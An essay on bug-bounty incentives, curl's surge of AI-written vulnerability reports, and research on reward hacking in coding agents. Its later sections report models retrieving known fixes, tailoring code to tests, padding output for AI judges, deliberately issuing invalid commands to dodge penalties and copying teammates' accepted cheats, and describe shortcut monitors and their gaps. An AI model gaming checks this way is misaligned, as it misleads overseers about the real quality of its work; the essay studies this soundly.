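Bug bounty programmes received many invalid reports long before language models could write them. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, cite platform figures for invalid reports, which include spam, false alarms and flaws outside a programme's rules. Bugcrowd's public programmes marked 34.5% of submissions invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. On HackerOne, the share was 54% before the platform began trying to reduce it in 2015. Some reporters ran automated scanners, which raise many false alarms, and submitted the results without checking them.

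Laszka and colleagues explain this with a model in which a hacker divides her time between finding possible flaws and checking them. Suppose she finds 100, of which 20 are real. If she checks none, she sends all 100 and gets paid for 20. If she checks 50 typical ones, she can discard about 40 false alarms and send the other 60, but she still gets paid for 20. Checking takes time and earns her nothing, so in the model she never does it, however large the bounty.

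In symbols, she spends time t on finding and v on checking, and her gain is

bΦD(t) − W(t + v),

where b is the bounty, D(t) the number of possible flaws she finds, Φ the share that are real, and W the value of an hour of her time. The checking time v appears only as a cost. The organisation, meanwhile, pays to process every report.

In the model, cutting the bounty would lead hackers to spend less time looking and send fewer reports, but the same share of each hacker's reports would be real. The overall share could still rise if the cut changed who took part. Other things being equal, hackers with a low Φ would be the first to find the work no longer worth their time.

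### Limits for reporters with poor records

HackerOne introduced "Signal Requirements", which let a programme accept reports only from people with a high enough ratio of valid to invalid submissions, and a "Rate Limiter", which caps how many reports a person can send in a given period. HackerOne credited these measures with reducing the share of invalid reports to around 25%.

In the example, a rule that half of a hacker's reports must be valid would let her submit 20 false alarms along with her 20 real flaws. She would have to discard the other 60 false alarms, and to identify them she would have to check about 75 of her 100 finds. Laszka and colleagues compared such a rule with a cap on reports and with their own policy, in which the organisation deducts money for each invalid report. They calculated the most each policy could improve the organisation's net benefit, first with identical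 hackers and then with a second group who are slower at checking.

| Policy | Identical hackers | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Cap on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

A single accuracy standard suits some hackers better than others, while a deduction lets each hacker check as much as is worthwhile for her. The cap is also risky, because a badly chosen one leaves the organisation worse off than having no policy. With a very small bounty, none of the policies helps, since hackers have too little reason to take part. The percentages come from illustrative parameters, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the percentages themselves.

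All three policies work only if a bad record follows the person who earned it. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes their report as not applicable, but Stenberg found that this worried only experienced users. A newcomer could open another account the following week, which also made bans ineffective. A programme can refuse accounts without a record, but most reports to curl come from people who have never sent it anything before, so such a rule would also shut out many honest reporters.

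### curl's bounty, 2019 to 2026

curl started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, paid the rewards. Over almost seven years the programme produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, or a little over $1,100 per flaw. Stenberg was proud of it and credited it with making curl better.

In earlier years the team had confirmed more than 15% of submissions as vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. AI slop explains only part of this drop. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were slop. If the other 80% had been as good as before, the confirmed share would still have been about 12%, so reports that were not obviously AI-written must have become much worse too. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of these reporters, and that they were better at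 hiding their use of it. He also wondered whether researchers had already found the easy flaws.

He tried several ways to discourage bad reports. The submission form included a question about whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could return under new names. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough.

In January 2026 he announced that the bounty would end on the last day of the month and that reports should go to GitHub instead of HackerOne. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

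Stenberg's announcement reported that HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Over the previous four quarters, curl's reports had risen sharply, while the others' had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Money may have attracted bad reports, but it doesn't explain why curl received so many more of them than other projects that also paid. Stenberg said the reason was still unknown.

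### After the payments stopped

On 4 February, Stenberg thought that ending the bounty might not make much difference, but in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February he reported fewer submissions, although some slop had reached the new inbox. Later that month, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood had largely stopped. Besides the end of the bounty, he offered two possible explanations: the move to GitHub might have put people off, or they might not yet have found the new address.

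GitHub suited the team badly, partly because it had no way to publish rejected reports, label them as slop or discuss a reporter in private. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne but still paid no rewards for reports.

Reports then increased to about double the 2025 rate, and their quality improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that the team was confirming 15–16% of submissions. By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day.

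| Period | Cash reward | Platform | Volume | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Rising | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Sharply down | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

### Did ending the payments improve the reports?

The share of reports that were confirmed roughly tripled within months of the last payment. AI models also became much better at finding real flaws during those months, so the decision to stop paying may not explain the increase. When someone asked on social media what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

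The number of reports doubled without a cash reward, which supports Stenberg's view that money was not the main attraction. The people sending them did not seem to expect payment. In his mid-March *Daniel's week* email, Stenberg noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since curl began announcing it in the file where researchers look up a project's reporting rules.

Good AI-assisted findings had also begun to arrive while curl was still paying bounties. In his email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. One of six reports that week was real, and two weeks later he counted one in nine. The combined rate is about 13%, well above the year's average, though 15 reports are too few to establish a trend.

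People from more than two dozen other projects, including Django, Git, the Linux kernel and Wireshark, told Stenberg that they were also getting more and better reports. His poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer, but it's unlikely that all these projects had just cancelled a bounty. Slop also reaches projects that have never offered a bounty. At FOSDEM, an audience member said that reports to one such project had increased by 600%.

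Better tools evidently did not improve reports everywhere. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false alarms or low-quality AI output. Bugcrowd's clients, which include companies such as Motorola and T-Mobile, were still paying. But outsiders often can't read the code of a company's products as they can read curl's, which makes it harder for an AI tool to find a real flaw and for its operator to check one.

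Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were sending guesses in the hope of $10,000. This could account for part of the drop in February and, as in Laszka and colleagues' model, some of the rise in quality. Better tools more likely explain most of the improvement, because they also explain the higher volume and the similar reports from other projects. A firmer answer would require monthly figures from a comparable project that kept paying bounties throughout the spring.

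The episode is also relevant to the three causes of poor contributions. Stenberg had the impression that many of the people who sent slop in 2025 sincerely believed they were helping. If their models could not distinguish real flaws from invented ones, a better model would improve their reports even if their motives stayed the same. But these people had still chosen to send claims they had not checked.

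### Real flaws in large numbers

AI tools have been very useful to curl. By the time of his FOSDEM talk, Stenberg had used them to find more than 100 bugs that professional audits, fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of unusual input) and other methods had missed. By May 2026, scans with tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in under a year. Aisle's engineers have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person.

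Most of the flaws are minor, but a few are not. In September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's OSS Scanner, reported one that could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would need an unlikely combination of conditions, so curl rated the flaw's severity high instead of critical. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team had brought its next release forward to 14 October to fix this flaw and 21 others.

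By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced since 2019. The project paid for almost none of this work, but companies employed some of the people doing it. A salaried employee earns nothing extra for another bogus report, much like the fixed-wage contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. But companies still have a use for high counts. Aisle announced its results with a headline about the 24 CVEs from one audit.

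Scans have overstated their findings even when nobody was paid per flaw. In May 2026, curl received a report from a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that the documentation already covered. The scan also identified about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

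In November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one suggested a fix that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the confirmation rate somewhat. 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth correcting, so the scanner was good at finding faults but poor at judging their importance. Stenberg says human reporters have the same weakness.

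A finding can also be correct and have almost no value. AI tools try combinations of curl's options that no real application is likely to use, then report whatever goes wrong. These reports resemble padding, although their senders may think they matter. curl's maintainers cannot ignore the ones that technically qualify as vulnerabilities, because a researcher can appeal and another body can then issue the CVE identifier. Each identifier also creates work for security teams around the world, who must check whether they need to update.

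Better reports have therefore not reduced the team's work. Of every 100 reports in 2025, about five were vulnerabilities and 95 were not. With twice as many reports and 15.5% of them confirmed, there are now 31 vulnerabilities and 169 other reports. Stenberg estimates that about 43% of reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, so about 86 of those 169 would still be useful, though less so than vulnerability reports. But the team has to read all 200, and many run to hundreds of lines. Real flaws take more work than false ones because someone must also write the fix and the advisory.

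In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest. Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while, and said no emergency had arisen. The reports resumed in August. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to submit low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where more people can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read the reports there, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

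### What other programmes did in 2026

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in the spring. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that it had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% for finding flaws and 20% for supporting fixes. HackerOne said that the program paused because people using AI were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. curl had stopped paying for a different reason, which was that too many reports were false.

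Node.js depended on the same fund. It still accepts and triages reports through HackerOne, but it no longer pays for them, according to iGuRu's *HackerOne stops bug bounty programs due to AI*. This is similar to the arrangement curl reached in March.

Google kept its rewards, which came to $17 million across its programme in 2025, but in March it stopped accepting AI-generated reports to its bounty for open-source software, as Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) also notes. Such a rule is hard to enforce if reporters conceal their use of AI, as they did at curl. It could also exclude a lot of good work. By autumn Stenberg saw signs of AI in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months, including those that led to real fixes.

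## What training rewards teach coding agents

Reports to curl improved when models improved, so much of the earlier slop probably came from models that could not do better. But developers improve coding models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. These rewards can teach a model to do the work, but they can also teach it just to pass the check used to judge success.

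### From a merged pull request to a reward

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how it trains coding agents. A typical task begins as a merged pull request that fixed a reported problem. An automated pipeline separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its earlier state. The pipeline keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. The agent receives the report and the old code, then tries to fix the problem by reading files, running commands and editing. A verifier, meaning whatever judges the attempt, then runs the tests, and the reward is positive only if they pass.

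The last step is to update the model. A common method compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below. The update makes the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. If one passing attempt repaired the bug and the other found a copy of the original fix, the update reinforces repairing and copying equally.

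This happens in commercial training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI company Poolside, describes a model whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real projects, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put it first on the public ranking, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The project history supplied with the tasks still contained the answers.

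Other tasks are artificial. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has an agent delete a feature from a working project. It then rewards its model Composer for rebuilding the feature so that the tests pass. The company reports that creating many such tasks led to unexpected reward hacking.

None of these rewards depends on the agent choosing a useful task, because someone else has already chosen it. Neil's complaint about the typo fixes was about the choice of task.

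### What tests and AI judges miss

Tests are easy to run, and they check how code behaves. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls test execution the most faithful reward for fixing reported issues. But tests don't measure whether a change is readable, fits the project's design or includes unnecessary code, which is partly why maintainers reject changes that pass them.

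Tests can also be wrong. The Qwen Team used an AI judge to look for faulty training tasks and found some whose instructions were only a few words long or referred to private chat discussions. Some tests required the agent to reproduce the original author's spelling mistakes. An agent that did sensible work on such a task would get no reward. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that an earlier model had never solved, so repeated failure doesn't always mean that an agent lacks ability.

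An AI judge can assess more. Developers usually give it a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and reward the model for each one the judge thinks it has met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the real quality of the answer, B the effect of the judge's biases and ε random error. Known biases include a preference for long answers and for flattery. Training raises J, and if adding text raises B more easily than thinking harder raises r, the model learns to add text.

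Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to answer questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge supplying the reward, and had three leading models check the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges' most common errors were crediting answers that met only part of a criterion and crediting claims that the answer never made.

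A second problem remained even with the strong judge. When the leading models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's, but without the rubric they preferred those from the model before training. The trained model's answers were more complete and mentioned more of what the rubric asked for, but they were less accurate, concise and relevant. This is the closest laboratory result to padding, although it comes from written answers, not code. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise reports that models trained for long enough learn to satisfy the judge without writing better responses.

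### Training on human approval

People notice qualities that tests and rubrics leave out, but they have limited time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards a model according to an automatic prediction of what people will approve.

Wen and colleagues first watched people check programs. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model wrote it before or after training. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after training, but those programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that both versions of the model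 got wrong, the rate of mistaken approval rose by 18.3 points. The trained model wrote less readable programs with fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

In a second experiment, on questions about long stories, mistaken approvals rose even more, by about 24 points. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The program giving the reward was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument for being convincing but could not check whether it was correct. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

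Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that real evaluators can't check long documents either and that many companies cut their training texts short. This is a fair reason for the judge to see only part of a text, but a weaker reason for the model to. A model that cannot find the right answer can only learn to sound right, so the experiment may show what happens when a model is rewarded for approval on a task it cannot do. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found that the software had cut short about a third of its problem descriptions too, so the size of that effect is also uncertain.

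Later work supports the general concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. All four kinds of misleading language the paper measured also became more common, including empty rhetoric and true statements that give a false impression. On political questions, the increases were modest, about 4% to 10%.

The Qwen Team trained a model on a more direct form of approval, the reactions of senior engineers to a coding assistant. It collected their conversations and had an AI model classify each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. Only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied engineers mostly moved on to their next request, and 20% were negative. Training on these reactions raised the model's success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real repair tasks, and from 14.8%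 to 28.1% on an internal benchmark.

These engineers had asked for the code and could complain if it didn't work. When an agent submits an unsolicited pull request, its user is the person operating it, who may be satisfied as soon as the request appears on a profile. The training data would not include the maintainer's irritation unless someone collected it.

### Monitoring how the agent got its answer

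In its largest experiment, the Qwen Team examined the shortcuts a model took to pass tests during training. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access where a task didn't need it. Some shortcuts were common but didn't help. For example, the model tailored its code to the visible tests in 30% of attempts, but those attempts passed less often than average. It found a copy of the solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% overall.

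The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, looks for suspicious patterns and reduces the reward for the steps involved. An AI reviewer regularly inspects new attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the list. The team compared a model trained this way with one trained without the monitor, on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, unmonitored | Clean passes, monitored | Shortcut passes, unmonitored | Shortcut passes, monitored |
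|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The total pass rate, counting both clean and shortcut passes, was 68.8% for the unmonitored model and 61.1% for the monitored one. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that took shortcuts. During unmonitored training, the pass rate stayed high while the clean rate fell sharply towards the end.

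The results also help show whether the model took shortcuts out of habit or because it could not solve the tasks. Counting failed attempts too, the share of attempts that used a shortcut fell from 37.76% to 1.31%, or about 36 points, while clean passes rose by about 20 points. So when the model stopped taking shortcuts, it apparently solved more than half of the tasks involved by legitimate means. Some of this could be new skill, because the monitored training rewarded only honest repairs. Still, it is hard to attribute the shortcuts entirely to inability.

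These figures depend on how the monitor defines a shortcut. An attempt that matches none of its patterns counts as clean, so an undiscovered shortcut would raise the clean score. Because the same system supplied both the penalty and the measurement, the model might have learned to avoid only the listed patterns. Checking the attempts with a separately designed auditor would help rule this out. Some of the forbidden behaviour would also be good practice at work. For example, a developer who finds that someone has already fixed her bug should use the fix.

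### Longer code for the same page

The Qwen Team's experiments with web pages are more relevant to padding. Tests can't measure whether a page looks right, so the team gave an AI judge the code, screenshots and a checklist averaging 26 items. The judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did but agreed with them on only 34–41% of individual comparisons.

When the team used such judges to supply rewards, models learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. The team then built a judge that operates the page. An AI model plans clicks and keystrokes, a program carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores recordings of the result. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the models did better on new tasks. The interactive judge could read the code too, so the improvement probably came from seeing whether the page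 worked.

Judges that can run software don't necessarily do so. For tasks that required building a whole program, the team asked an AI agent to evaluate the result. At first it often just read the code and approved buggy programs that looked plausible. Sometimes it repaired the program before grading it, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. Better instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even more detailed version lowered it to 59.6%. A project that uses an AI reviewer to sort pull requests could run into the same problems.

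### Shortcuts in current models

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor's Naman Jain examined whether commercially available models were taking shortcuts in mid-2026. He had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. When Jain removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

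Opus's score fell by 14 points under the restrictions. It would have fallen by about 55 if the model had needed the fix every time it retrieved one, so Opus could apparently have solved around three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. This estimate is rough because it compares two separate sets of attempts. The restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, which would make the estimate too low. As in the Qwen experiment, the model often took a shortcut it did not need.

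The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, and OpenAI's GPT models generally lost less than Opus 4.8. Jain therefore concludes that newer, more capable models cheat more, although the GPT results don't fit this well. An operator can also encourage this trained habit without asking for it. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the model was told to keep working without stopping.

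In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tried to remove every source of the answer and tested whether models would still look for it. Eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, each made three attempts at 20 tasks from Linux and two other large projects. Nearly all the models searched for the original fix at some point, and some went on to search the rest of the machine. They searched mostly on harder tasks, meaning those that models solved on some attempts and failed on others. Two easy tasks prompted no searches.

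Gui calls this a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so differences between them must come from the models. But Gui did not have access to their training, and a model might also search because programmers commonly look for existing fixes. The Qwen Team's comparison is better evidence that training matters, because the team changed the reward while keeping the model and tasks the same.

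Cheating rates vary so much between set-ups that no single figure describes a model. Opus 4.8 looked up most of its successful answers in Jain's study, but in Gui's it made only one suspicious search, for a task that arguably required it. Jain gave it web access and let it edit the code, while Gui blocked the network and gave it read-only access. These restrictions can't fully explain the difference, because most of the other models in Gui's study at least tried to use the blocked network.

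Opus 4.6 barely depended on retrieved fixes in Jain's tests, but it had the highest cheating rate, 76.1%, in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Five of the seven agents exceeded 50%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%. Asking the agents to produce valid results did not reliably reduce cheating.

### Cheating that spreads through accepted work

Agents increasingly read one another's work, and in open source they can read every change a project has accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how such examples affect them. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

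Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling team members that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it. The sentence only explained how code was accepted, and the agents' instructions still prohibited cheating.

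Examples had a larger effect. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected only partly prevented this. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take the label as permission to cheat and learn how from the example. The cheat was also the only example of code that passed, since every honest program failed.

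A warning from an honest agent worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record said it had been accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Hidden tests may not catch much by themselves, since *EvilGenie* (2025), another set of programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, found that they added little to what an AI judge detected.

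Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not always last. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% compared with 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

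Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first taught small models how the testing software worked, then rewarded them for passing tests that a program could trick into reporting success. During this training, the models learned to trick the tests. In a related experiment, explicit instructions not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

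Hu and colleagues then showed the cheating models' programs to other agents as reference material for new tasks. With ten examples from the most influential source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. This nearly reverses Vaid's ranking of the companies, though the model versions and methods of cheating were different. Some of the weaker models may have had low rates because they were unable to copy the trick. Having an agent review the code reduced the number of cheats that got through, but separate reviewers also rejected some legitimate programs.

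A project's history of merged pull requests resembles the shared record in these experiments, because merging marks a change as accepted. An agent that reads this history for guidance could learn that the project accepts trivial changes. Neither study tested this, and a project's history normally contains plenty of useful work that agents could copy instead.

### Rewarding acceptance itself

No published experiment appears to train agents to get pull requests merged, or to make as many contributions as possible, and then measure how useful the work is. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes rewards for passing tests, resembling a known fix, finding relevant material and matching learned preferences, but none for merges. The argument that rewarding merges or the number of contributions would lead agents to pad their work relies on analogies.

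Cursor has come closest, by training models on its users' decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained a model that suggests code as a person types. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, making a suggestion earns an average of

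0.75p − 0.25(1 − p),

which is positive when p exceeds 25%. The loss works like the deposit in the earlier calculation for pull requests. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Rewarding a model for accepted suggestions doesn't have to make it suggest more, as long as rejected suggestions are penalized. Without that penalty, the model would maximize its reward by suggesting something every time. A count of merged pull requests has the same weakness, since rejected pull requests usually carry no penalty.

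Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned some unwanted behaviors from a similar reward. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor updates the model as often as every five hours based on how users respond. At one stage Cursor discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

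The team argues that reward hacking is easier to notice with real users than in simulated tests, because users complain when they don't get what they want. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These modest gains suggest that acceptance can be a useful reward when the person accepting the work needs it.

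A merge would be a noisier reward. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that agents had submitted to real projects. Projects that had merged at most 40% of the agents' earlier pull requests they had decided on accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. The quality of the fixes may also have differed between these projects, but an agent trained on merges could probably get much more reward by finding lenient projects, without writing better code.

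Researchers could test the effect of rewards directly by training copies of one model on the same set of open issues, rewarding one for merges, another for the number of pull requests and a third for fixing what users had reported. Maintainers who didn't know which copy had written a change would judge its value. The agents would have to choose which issues to work on, because otherwise the experiment could not detect a preference for trivial work.

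### Can a trained shortcut become padding?

There is a serious objection to applying these results to open source. In most of the experiments, an agent broke a rule while trying to complete an assigned task, but padding usually breaks no rule, and Neil's typo fixes were correct. Vaid's agents also faced a test that honest work could not pass, which is unusual in a real project. If an operator tells an agent to fix typos and it does, its training has very little to do with the result.

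In some cases, models added or rearranged material because doing so raised their scores, without breaking rules or facing impossible tests. The Qwen Team's models wrote longer web pages because the judge rewarded length, and Mahmoud and colleagues' model gave fuller answers that were worse overall. Jackson and colleagues mention a model that split code into needlessly small functions to improve a measure of complexity. Wang and Huang's theory predicts similar behavior when an evaluation leaves out something that matters.

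But all three models were carrying out assigned work, and none of them went looking for unnecessary work. Their training would more readily explain a useful pull request with too much code, superfluous tests or an overconfident description than a pull request that nobody needed. The operator's instructions would normally explain the latter, unless the developer had trained the agent to maximise its number of contributions.

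## Agent changes that pass tests but are not worth merging

Developers usually report how well an agent repairs software as the share of tasks on which its change passes the tests. Maintainers want more than passing tests before they merge a change. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study that measured the difference between passing tests and being worth merging by showing agents' changes to maintainers.

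### Maintainers review the changes

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects involved: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether to merge each one or ask for changes.

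METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers whether a human or an agent had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. They thought most of the rest were nearly ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

Because reviewers sometimes refuse good work, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if a model's changes pass the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers would merge them on 34%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 50%, and the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate shrinks from 36 points to 20. The adjustment reduced the average gap across the five models from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the changes that pass.

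The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the 43-point gap may reflect one person's standards as much as the agents' work.

Maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed an ordinary failure. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's changes were acceptable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

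Some conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' changes and asked reviewers to overlook missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work during review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The reviewers also had no automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes from their projects' history.

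The study covers models released up to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests. When it had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, it found a valid change on only one task.

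OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many more errors among the hardest tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

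In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the original pull request fixed three problems and its tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent includes only one.

If maintainers would have merged some of the changes that failed such tests, the gap METR reported is somewhat too large. This would not affect its finding that maintainers refused many changes that passed.

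OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks, presumably because these were in their training data. A model that has memorized the fix can supply a function name that the task description doesn't specify. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

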